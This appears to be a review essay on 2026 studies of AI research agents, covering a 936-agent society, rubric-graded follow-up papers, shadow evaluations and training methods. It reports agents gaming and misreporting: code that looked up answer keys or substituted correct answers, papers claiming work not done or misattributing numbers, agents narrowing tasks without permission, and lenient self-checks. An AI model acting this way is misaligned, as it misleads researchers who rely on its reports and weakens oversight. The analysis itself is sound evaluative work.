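*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, *A Society of AI Scientists*, about an experiment in which agents had many colleagues, unlike agents in single runs. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They published 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. The experiment began with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. Human operators set the topics and budgets and supplied the machines, but were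 meant to leave all programming, debugging and editing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

Most studies trained or probed open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents published their code and data, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Another agent could therefore check a claim by recomputing its numbers.

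In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours of posting a headline result. This count can't be compared directly with the much worse-looking results from AutoResearchEval, which counts runs that left at least one severe flaw in place. An agent could correct one claim and still leave such a flaw. Maier also doesn't report how many claims needed correction, so the other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their errors.

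### Checking by running the code

The agents checked one another well when they ran or read the code. Agents auditing the work recomputed its main findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the reported numbers matched the files, though the experiments could still have been badly designed.

Reading the code could reveal such problems. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editors and referees. When its referees were unavailable, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor posted a warning, and within two minutes another agent had checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked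 into the experiment, and retracted the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all submissions were broken, this objection would raise the probability that a paper is broken from 50% to only 52% (11 of 21).

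The criticisms became much more useful once an agent, acting as guest editor, wrote scripts to test 276 of them against the authors' own data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A referee who only read the text could raise a good question, but someone had to run a test to find out whether it mattered. The high success rate of the major criticisms also means that many mistaken conclusions had survived until then.

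Agents misinterpreted results even when the numbers were right. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. If a new training method improves accuracy by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 13, the result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a large benefit. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, a limit on requests caused thousands of errors, which the agent plotted as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

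### Rigour and novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but introduced far fewer novel concepts, though both findings need qualifying.

The first rests on a blinded comparison of 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models, judging from the text alone, scored the agents' papers 2.01 points higher on a 10-point scale for rigour and 2.08 points higher for how well their claims matched the evidence. In the same experiment, all 21 text-only judge setups tested failed a simple test involving scrambled words, so high scores from such judges are weak evidence of quality. The second score also seems inconsistent with the agents' own journal, which flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of submissions. According to Maier, the agents'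 overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured pipeline for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

Humans scored only 0.39 points higher than agents on novelty in this comparison. The gap was far larger in continual learning, the study of how models acquire new skills without losing old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies in that field with 166 human papers from major conferences. They found that 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves.

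The comparison overstates the difference between agents and humans, because conference reviewers had selected the human papers for novelty and improved results, while the agent studies had gone through no such selection. Agents also received credit for negative results, which may have encouraged them to diagnose a problem without offering a remedy. A fairer comparison would use all human submissions, including rejected ones. Agents could well still do worse, because even when they asked the same question as humans, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

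### Why these agents may have corrected themselves more

The rate of correction probably depended partly on how easy it was to rerun experiments. An agent could recompute a claim from a saved file and show within minutes that it was wrong. The rate may not transfer to projects that depend on slow experiments or scarce samples, where such quick checks would not be possible.

The agents in the larger experiment also had a reason to revisit their claims, because they posted results where others could see them. They sometimes returned hours later with a correction. In AutoResearchEval, the agent wrote its review at the end of a single timed session, and no one else read the report before it counted as final. Some apparent self-correction in the larger experiment began with someone else, as when the editor's warning led an agent to audit its own paper. Such help was limited because many agents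 ran on related models and shared blind spots.

The incentives also differed. Negative results earned as much credit as positive ones and other agents cited them just as often, so an agent lost little by withdrawing a positive claim. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. AutoResearchEval, by contrast, asked for a finding that "resolves the open question", which gives an agent some reason to keep a clear answer even after its review has undermined it.

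These conditions occurred together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The best available clue is that all 35 laboratories had access to the shared server and the chat rooms, but only the first, with its replication pipeline, produced papers that scored above the human ones. This suggests that required replication improved the work more than the presence of other agents did, although the first laboratory may have differed in other ways, such as its topics and the time it had.

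## Open research questions judged by the scientists who set them

Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a research result was worth having, though a project's files can be used to check its claims. AI models did most of that judging in AutoResearchEval, with its 45 failure patterns, and in the society of 936 agents. In three studies from 2026, scientists judged the models' answers to their own research questions.

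Peer review is the usual way to grade research that has no reference answer, but it is inconsistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

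One alternative is for a scientist to list in advance what a good paper on the question must contain, so that a model can check papers against the list without knowing the answer. Another is to give the finished paper to someone who has already spent months on the same question to review. This takes days of an expert's time, but the expert can catch faults that nobody thought to list.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

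For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought each could merit publication if done well. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

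Claude Opus 5 drafted the task descriptions and grading rubrics, and the scientists made 112 corrections. One task is to find a better way of choosing the next measurement in an automated experiment, so that fewer are needed to reconstruct an unknown function. The draft called for an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. In the corrected version, the top grade requires the new method to match the final error of two existing methods on at least four of the functions, with at most half the measurements. A judge can check this without knowing what the new method should be.

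Each rubric covers three conditions. Integrity means the paper describes the work truthfully, for instance that every number traces to a log. Completeness means the required files are there, and sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. The agents knew all the conditions in advance. The conditions are necessary only, so a paper could meet them all and still be dull.

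Nine agents each attempted all 15 tasks. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the scaffold restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times. An item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

| Agent's base model | Integrity items passed | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Other rubric items passed | Papers meeting at least 90% of success conditions (of 15) |
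|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 83.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% | 0 |

No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. Most of the others lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. The judge faulted 83 papers for missing the scientific targets. The remaining 52 failed for other reasons, such as departing from the required method or explaining the results poorly.

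Working longer did not obviously help. For any one agent, longer runs scored no better than shorter ones. The median time per paper ranged from 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What the agents did when their work fell short

Lee, Kim and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs to find out why the papers failed. In 58 runs, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement, but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or making an easier comparison.

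One run by Claude Fable 5 shows how a lenient check can mislead an agent for the rest of a project. The agent planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, n_k = 6 and n_k = 7, but the launch script included them only at n_k = 7. The agent then wrote a program to check whether all the runs had finished, and took the list of expected runs from that script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled the four planned runs at n_k = 6.

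If P is the set of planned runs, S the scheduled runs and F the finished runs, the program calculated

|F ∩ S| / |S| = 41/41

when the agent needed

|F ∩ P| / |P| = 41/45

This assumes that the other 41 were all in the plan. The first ratio reaches 100% whenever every scheduled run finishes, even if the launch script leaves out planned runs. The agent kept trusting the program in later reviews. Checking against the original plan would have exposed the gap immediately.

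The example of insufficient backtracking is more debatable. GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to describe the surroundings of an atom in simulations of metals. Its method beat the existing one when trained on 80% of the data, but did worse when trained on all of it. After many attempts at improvement, the method was still worse on all three additional metals and needed too much training data. The agent acknowledged this and wrote the paper anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues accept that reporting a failed method honestly is good scientific practice, but they object that the agent stopped pursuing the goal when it had no time limit and could have tried a different approach. However, human scientists also have to stop at some point, and the audit doesn't establish when the agent should have stopped.

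The audit probably provides little evidence about the two agents with the highest item scores. It supposedly covers all nine agents, but its 64 runs came from an earlier set of 105 papers, the number seven agents would produce on 15 tasks. The paper's description of the experiment also lists only seven models, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The audit had no fully successful papers for comparison, so its counts can't show how much each behaviour contributed to failure.

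### What counts as an integrity failure

Lee, Kim and colleagues say the 114 papers "are not honest", a phrase that suggests deliberate deception. The most common problem, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as if a program had computed them.

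Some of the mismatches are small. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's written reasons and found one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Both claims are false, and a reader would want them corrected, but they could easily come from an agent that mistakenly reported its plan instead of what it had done.

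Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were not results, traced 158 to the right experiment, and could not do so for the other 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. They conclude that the agents' errors are mostly real numbers that have been misattributed, and seldom numbers with no source.

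The count is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The same study took reported numbers, altered their last digits to make them wrong, and searched the files for the altered values. It found 88% of them, because the files contain so many numbers. It found 89% of the unsupported numbers, or 81% after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers. An agent that invented every unsupported number could have produced much the same result. In one case, the only match for a reported multiplier of 1.57 was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which is surely a coincidence. The baseline's fidelity is a much more convincing example of misattribution, because the matching value is the same measure from a closely related run. Counting only matches of that kind would give better evidence.

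### How much the verdicts depend on the grading

A single failed item fails the whole paper, so the formula for pass^k applies here too, with items in place of attempts. If a paper had 40 items, an agent with GPT-6 Astra's rate of 97.8% would pass all of them only about 41% of the time.

The actual integrity rubrics are shorter. The counts in Alfaqeeh and colleagues give an average of about 18 items per paper, for a predicted pass rate of 67%, close to the 73% of papers that GPT-6 Astra passed. The formula predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 88.7% per item, would pass about 12% of its papers. It passed 40%, so its errors must be concentrated in some papers.

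The rest of the rubric has roughly 61 items per paper. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 83.6%, the chance of passing all of them would be less than 1 in 50,000. An agent would need a 98.9% pass rate to have an even chance. The count of zero valid papers is therefore a poor measure of how close the agents came, and the 90% threshold in the table is more informative. A strict rule makes sense for integrity, since one invented result can ruin a paper, but it makes less sense to treat a missing log as equivalent to a missed scientific target.

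GPT-6 Astra was the judge and also got the highest score. Lee, Kim and colleagues chose it as judge because it was more consistent than Claude Opus 5.5, but a consistent judge can still favour its own work. When each model graded the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude.

To check whether GPT-6 Astra had favoured OpenAI's agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude also placed the OpenAI agents first by a wide margin, so favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead. But Claude was much more lenient on integrity, passing 12 papers where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. It passed 7 of the 24 papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed 1 of the 6 that GPT-6 Astra had passed. Simply applying these rates to all 135 papers would give about 50 passes instead of 21.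 Thirty papers are too few to make that estimate reliable, but the reported count of 114 failures clearly depends on the judge.

A program without a language model can also check each number in a paper, by searching the agent's result files for the same value and comparing the labels around the two. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable each agent's numbers are. They argue that the program works equally well on every agent's files because, in the hand-labelled sample, it certified about half of the traceable numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the others alike.

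That can't hold for the full collection. The program finds half of the traceable numbers, so it can't correctly certify more than half of all numbers, and about 92% of its certifications are correct. It must therefore work better on the two OpenAI agents' files, perhaps because those agents label their results more clearly. Clear labels help anyone checking a paper, but part of the gap must reflect labelling rather than accuracy.

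Lee, Kim and colleagues also compared the judge's assessments with the scientists' own. Each scientist read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and explained whether they met the goal, what a reviewer would criticise and how they compared with the original paper. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the scientists' points about whether the follow-ups met the goal. The rubrics covered 55 of the scientists' 73 criticisms of scientific quality, and the judge's assessments matched 35 of those, or just under half of all 73.

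One point the judge missed was the scientist's complaint that the literature review in a paper on metals summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge found comparisons with several earlier methods and rated the review as substantive.

The comparison uses the scientists' criticisms as the standard, so it can show which faults the judge missed but not which ones it wrongly found. A judge that failed every item would agree with every criticism. The scientists also were not asked to audit the logs, so their answers don't validate the integrity verdicts.

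### Two papers reviewed by the authors of unpublished studies

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and had the paper's authors review what it wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers know the question unusually well.

They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in one is whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. In the other, the task is to build a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data differ from the old in ways that lower a model's accuracy, but ignore harmless changes. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits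 for graphics processors.

The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 (a "reject") and the detector paper 1 (a "strong reject"). They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the writing, and the lack of a substantial new contribution.

The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and compiled finished papers. Humans had to fix a fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed the collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

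The agents also did not try to make their results look better than they were. They dropped attractive claims when tests contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the problem each time.

But the agents dropped some ideas after tests that were too weak to refute them. In the detector project, the agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial changes to the data, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that information from inside the model offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent raised the same objection in its final review of its own paper, noting that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a conclusion, but it submitted the paper anyway.

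In the personality project, the agent planned to try three methods over about 42 hours of exploration. It saw some positive results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours, without trying the other two. Both agents then went through many rounds of review by their own AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. They responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

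The instructions may have encouraged this. They required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed to answer the question, so the natural response was to write a paper with a negative result, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But the instructions don't explain why the agents stopped looking for alternatives when they still had days left.

Cong Lu, who helped create the AI Scientist, an earlier system for writing research papers, blames part of the failure on the scaffold. In *Nature*'s news story about the study, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), he says the scaffold had too few guardrails and a stricter one, like his own, would easily solve some of the problems. Sayash Kapoor, one of the study's lead researchers, replies that his team tried to give the agent a fair chance, extended its deadline, and is now testing better models and scaffolds.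 Both have some stake in the question, because Lu builds such systems and Kapoor is a well-known sceptic.

The fault in the OpenClaw scaffold crashed the agent's session five times in the personality project and 14 times in the detector project, and each reset erased some of the agent's working history. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the resets mattered, because the two papers were similarly poor. But the project with more resets got the lower score, and two projects are too few to tell whether that was a coincidence.

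A rerun of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is better evidence that the problems extend beyond OpenClaw. The agent's experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution, though it found a dataset with real changes. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and Stephan Rabanser, who was on the core team that ran the study, co-wrote the original detector paper. Some of the defects don't depend on the reviewers' judgment, however. Both papers exceeded the page limit, for example, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The larger limitation is that the study covered only two projects. An agent that could answer 70% of such questions would still fail both about 9% of the time. In its essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI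 research*, the team says it plans to continue these evaluations regularly.

### How scientists rate ideas from language models

Authors who review an agent's work may also prefer the approach they took themselves. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) provides some evidence of this. In a survey, the researchers invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed for the puzzles in their own papers. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

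A model extracted the puzzle and its background from each preprint, and a filter discarded cases where the extracted text revealed the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed answers. Each scientist rated five answers on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to pursue them.

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to pursue them. This preference could be bias or sound judgement, as an author may have good evidence for the hypothesis they chose. More senior scientists were also less willing to pursue the models' ideas, even ideas they rated just as highly. An original author's score in a shadow evaluation may therefore depend on more than the quality of the agent's work.

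The models seldom proposed null hypotheses. A null hypothesis here predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug thought to reduce inflammation has no effect on it. Humans proposed one in only 0.8% of their papers, and every model proposed some, but at a much lower rate. In 90.6% of the cases where humans had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did.

Authors often know their preliminary results when they write down a hypothesis, whereas the models saw only the puzzle and its background, which could explain part of the difference. But the gap remained when the models could read the paper's introduction or search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid nulls from the published literature, where most findings are positive. Humans also proposed few nulls, so the gap can account for only a small part of what goes wrong in agents' research.

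The agent in the detector project was quick to settle for a null, but that differs from proposing one, which models rarely do. To propose a null, a scientist has to know which effect the field expects and have a reason to doubt it. The detector agent expected its ideas to work and adopted the negative conclusion only after they had failed in small tests.

The survey results are also a reason for caution about using AI to judge open-ended research. When models rated the same hypotheses, their scores correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35. The models gave nearly everything a moderately high score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Two judge models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale. Perfect agreement is unrealistic because experts also disagree with each other. In a separate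 set of conference reviews, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

In the shadow evaluations, at least the agents' own AI reviewers were harsher, and they never accepted a draft. This doesn't show that they could distinguish good research from bad, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

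The scientists in the survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI and didn't rate human ones alongside them, so their ratings can't show whether they would have preferred a colleague's ideas under the same conditions. The models also proposed their hypotheses in a single attempt, without running experiments or revising anything based on the results.

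## Attempts to repair the failures, and whether they lie in the model or the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether an agent that reasons badly only needs a better start. Before a new attempt, they placed part of an earlier run in the agent's history, so that the agent continued as if it had taken those steps itself. Other researchers have changed the scaffold so that agents must record and test their beliefs, or have trained the base model on simulated research.

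### Continuing from part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues reused traces from their reliability runs. For each new attempt, a program picked a successful or failed trace at random and copied either its first one or two steps or all but its last one or two. The program also repeated the copied tool calls, so if the earlier agent had added chloride to a sample, the new agent's simulated sample also contained chloride.

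In property prediction, a workflow domain, one or two steps from a successful run raised agents' success rate above their baseline, and the rate rose gradually as they received more. Steps from failed runs did limited harm in this domain, where agents still succeeded at least 40% of the time. In ion identification and spectroscopy, one or two steps from a successful run made little difference and sometimes left agents below their baseline. Success jumped only when agents received all but the last one or two steps, and the same late jump occurred in retrosynthesis. Agents in ion identification and spectroscopy succeeded at most 12% of the time when their history contained the late steps of a failed run.

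An agent that continues a nearly complete run may find the answer in the run's history. In the ion task, an agent that starts just before submission can read that the white solid dissolved in hot water, that chromate produced a yellow solid, and that the sample must contain lead, so it only has to repeat that conclusion. If the earlier run failed, its history probably names the wrong ion, and the agent can repeat that too. The failed run may also have used up much of the limited sample, leaving the new agent too little for a better test.

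The first steps of a run may contain hardly any reasoning. An agent in spectroscopy has to request a spectrum whether or not it later interprets it well, so copying that request gives the next agent little help. A simple model shows how much depends on where the difficulty lies. If a run has n steps that must all succeed, each with probability s, an agent that starts after k good steps succeeds with probability

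s^(n − k)

If each of ten steps succeeds with probability s = 0.93, the agent's success rate rises from 48% with no injected history to 56% when the history supplies the first two steps and 93% when it supplies the first nine. Property prediction shows this kind of gradual rise. If instead nine of the steps always succeed and the eighth, interpreting the evidence, succeeds half the time, supplying the first two steps changes nothing, but success jumps from 50% to 100% once the history includes the interpretation. The injected history doesn't improve the agent's reasoning in either case.

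The experiment therefore shows that the difficulty comes late in hypothesis-driven runs, which fits the low scores for reasoning and validation subtasks. It doesn't support the abstract's claim that faulty reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful runs, because it measured success, not reasoning patterns, and success rose sharply in that condition. A more informative version would give agents all the measurements from a successful run but none of the interpretations. Ríos-García and colleagues tested only the two ends of the run, not the middle, where an agent usually has to choose between hypotheses.

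*Unsatz* (2026) tests whether a correct program for one problem helps agents solve a related one, without giving them the answer. The agents experiment in simulated worlds and write programs that predict what will happen. Agents that had a correct program for one world solved a related world with the same mechanism in 15 of 42 episodes, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. General ability probably doesn't explain the gain, because both groups rarely solved a control world that lacked the mechanism (2 of 42 and 1 of 64 episodes). Agents can evidently build on good earlier work, but even with a correct program they failed nearly two thirds of the time.

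### What token confidence can show

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Ríos-García and colleagues averaged the logarithm of the top token's probability over everything gpt-oss wrote in each domain. The mean was about −0.20 in the workflow domains and −0.27 in ion identification, spectroscopy and retrosynthesis, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 82% and 76%. They link the lower confidence in the latter three domains to the failure of early injections.

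The link is weak, because token probabilities measure how predictable the text is. Workflow agents write a lot of predictable text, such as file paths, standard code and repeated settings. Spectroscopy agents output the structures of unfamiliar molecules, which can often be written in several equally valid ways. A model could put nearly all its probability on one molecule and still split it among the different ways of writing that molecule.

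Confidence was also a poor guide to success. Property prediction and catalyst surfaces were among the domains where gpt-oss was most confident, yet with ReAct it solved none of the tasks in either. The comparison covers only a handful of domains, and only one model because the developers of Claude and GPT-4o don't release the probabilities needed to measure confidence. A better test would compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, using only the tokens with which the agent chooses one hypothesis over another.

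### Making the agent record its beliefs

In July 2026, Izumi Takahara and Teruyasu Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a scaffold with a registry of hypotheses, in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. For each hypothesis, the agent must enter a statement, a testable prediction, and the probability that the statement is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching evidence, and it can't delete anything.

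They tested it on questions about crystals. A fixed machine-learned model calculates the forces between atoms, and the agent has to find out which crystal structure this force model predicts to be most stable for each compound in a family, and why. The agent's base model learned plenty of relevant chemistry in training, but not how this particular force model behaves.

In one cycle, the agent studied double perovskites, crystals in which two different metals can be arranged in several ways. It proposed that the compatibility of the metals' electron states decides the arrangement, gave this hypothesis a probability of 0.50, and tested it with simulations. The protocol requires the agent to say whether each result supports the hypothesis, certify that the calculation is sound, and enter a new probability. By the end of testing, the probability was 0.14. The software allows the verdict "refuted"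 only at 0.2 or below and "supported" only at 0.8 or above, so the agent could close the hypothesis as refuted. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, tested it, and refuted it too, at 0.18.

Such a record lets others challenge the agent's inferences. By Bayes' rule, a fall in probability from 0.50 to 0.14 is justified if the evidence is about six times as likely when the hypothesis is false as when it is true. The agent wrote down the new number without doing this calculation, but a crystallographer can look at the simulations and judge whether they were evidence that strong.

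Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with a planning agent that had the same base model (GPT-5.5), goal and computing tools, and ran each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on changing a stated belief. Under the protocol, a change of belief came directly after evidence 78% of the time. But the scoring makes this result almost inevitable, because a call to the evidence tool counts as evidence and, whenever the number changes, also as a change of belief. The planning agent had no such tool. The comparison shows that GPT-5.5 uses the forms it is given, but it doesn't show which agent explained the crystals better.

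Some evidence suggests that the recorded beliefs were sound. In each of three tasks, the agent ended with a rule that it rated between 0.90 and 0.97, and it checked the rule by predicting the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined. However, every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favoured hypotheses rigorously enough. The agent also decides which results count as valid and assigns the ratings that permit each verdict, so the thresholds constrain it less than they seem to.

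For now, the protocol has made beliefs easier to audit, and nobody has shown that it makes them more accurate. The Brier score could settle this. It is the average of

(P − o)²

where P is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A claim rated 0.97 scores 0.0009 if it is true and 0.94 if it is false, and lower is better. Because the force model is fixed, an independent program could calculate the favoured structures of new compounds and score both agents' predictions.

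*EvoBelief* (2026), another scaffold that stores explicit rules, moves part of the check outside the agent. In a simulated reactor laboratory, the agent tests rival formulas that relate a property of a crystal to the reactor setting it needs. The agent then commits to the surviving formula's prediction before trying a crystal it has held back, so it can't adjust the prediction to fit the result. Every completed run followed this sequence, but this doesn't show whether the unfinished runs did.

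How much such a scaffold helps an agent depends on the base model. On one of the crystal tasks, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, GPT-5.4-mini 6.7 and GPT-4.1 4.0. GPT-5.5 resolved or explicitly shelved all of its hypotheses, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis. This is another case of evidence non-uptake, but the registry makes it visible.

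### Training models on research

Training could give a model better habits that it keeps in any scaffold. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is a lack of examples, since published papers leave out most of the failed experiments, discarded ideas and changes of mind that led to them. Deciding what to reward is also hard. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the right objective can change during an investigation. An odd result that looks like a failure under the original objective may be the agent's most valuable finding.

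Simulated worlds avoid part of this problem, because a program stores the hidden truth and can check any answer against it. Lorup (2026) built 27 families of such worlds in *Openhagen Worlds*. A difficulty level is included only if a scripted solver that reasons from the evidence succeeds at least 75% of the time and the strongest script that skips the deduction succeeds at most 25%.

Lorup trained a nine-billion-parameter model mainly on its own successful runs. On new worlds from the families used in training, the success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8%. On three families not used in training, it rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, though the rate for one of the three stayed at zero. Part of the gain came from better formatting, since the share of runs ending in an invalid reply fell from 9.0% to 1.6%.

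Reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts, improved a narrower skill by much more. The agent reads a claim about a treatment together with the laboratory's data, analyses the data, designs a replication within a budget, and then decides whether to retain, revise or reject the claim or declare the evidence insufficient. After training on 384 such cases, the model's success rate on 30 new ones rose from 22.1% to 72.1%. Its success rate on a different laboratory task, comparing two measurement methods, did not improve (14.1% before training and 12.5% after).

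The same training raised the score on a broader set of laboratory analyses from 50.1% to 60.5%, but it also raised the share of items completed in the required format from 81.3% to 97.6%. On the 505 items that both versions answered, accuracy barely changed. The model had learned to finish its work more reliably, with little sign that its general reasoning improved. Lorup, whose company licenses the worlds, reports only one training run of each kind.

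In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for the steps of an analysis as well as its end. Each task has a hidden graph of the analyses needed to support a claim, such as fitting a model and then checking its assumptions. If a task requires N analyses, the agent earns 1/(N + 1) for each one that a program verifies and another 1/(N + 1) for a valid final submission, but it earns nothing if it jumps straight to the right conclusion.

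Rewarding single steps worked better than rewarding whole runs. On a benchmark of data-science workflows, the 14-billion-parameter base model succeeded 32.4% of the time. Training it to imitate verified examples raised this to 46.8%. Adding rewards for whole runs brought it to 49.5%, and rewards for single steps brought it to 56.3%. On business data, however, the model trained with step rewards reached only 17.8%, up from 12.4%, while a specialised model about half its size scored 38.9%.

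The hidden graph comes from a reference analysis, so the agent learns to carry out a procedure someone has already worked out. The training is therefore most relevant to workflow tasks. It does not specifically reward dropping a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues call verified progress a proxy for scientific quality.

Other researchers have focused on the choice of experiment. The usual measure is information gain, the amount by which a result reduces uncertainty:

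information gain = H(before) − H(after)

Here H is entropy, measured in bits. If silver and lead are equally likely, H is 1 bit. A hot-water test that separates them perfectly yields 1 bit of information, and adding more chloride yields none. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) trained a model to simulate the outcomes of biology experiments, then used the simulations to pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The first experiments chosen this way yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the first experiments chosen by the best prompted model. Over longer sequences of experiments, at least one version of the method had only a slight advantage over Claude Opus 5.

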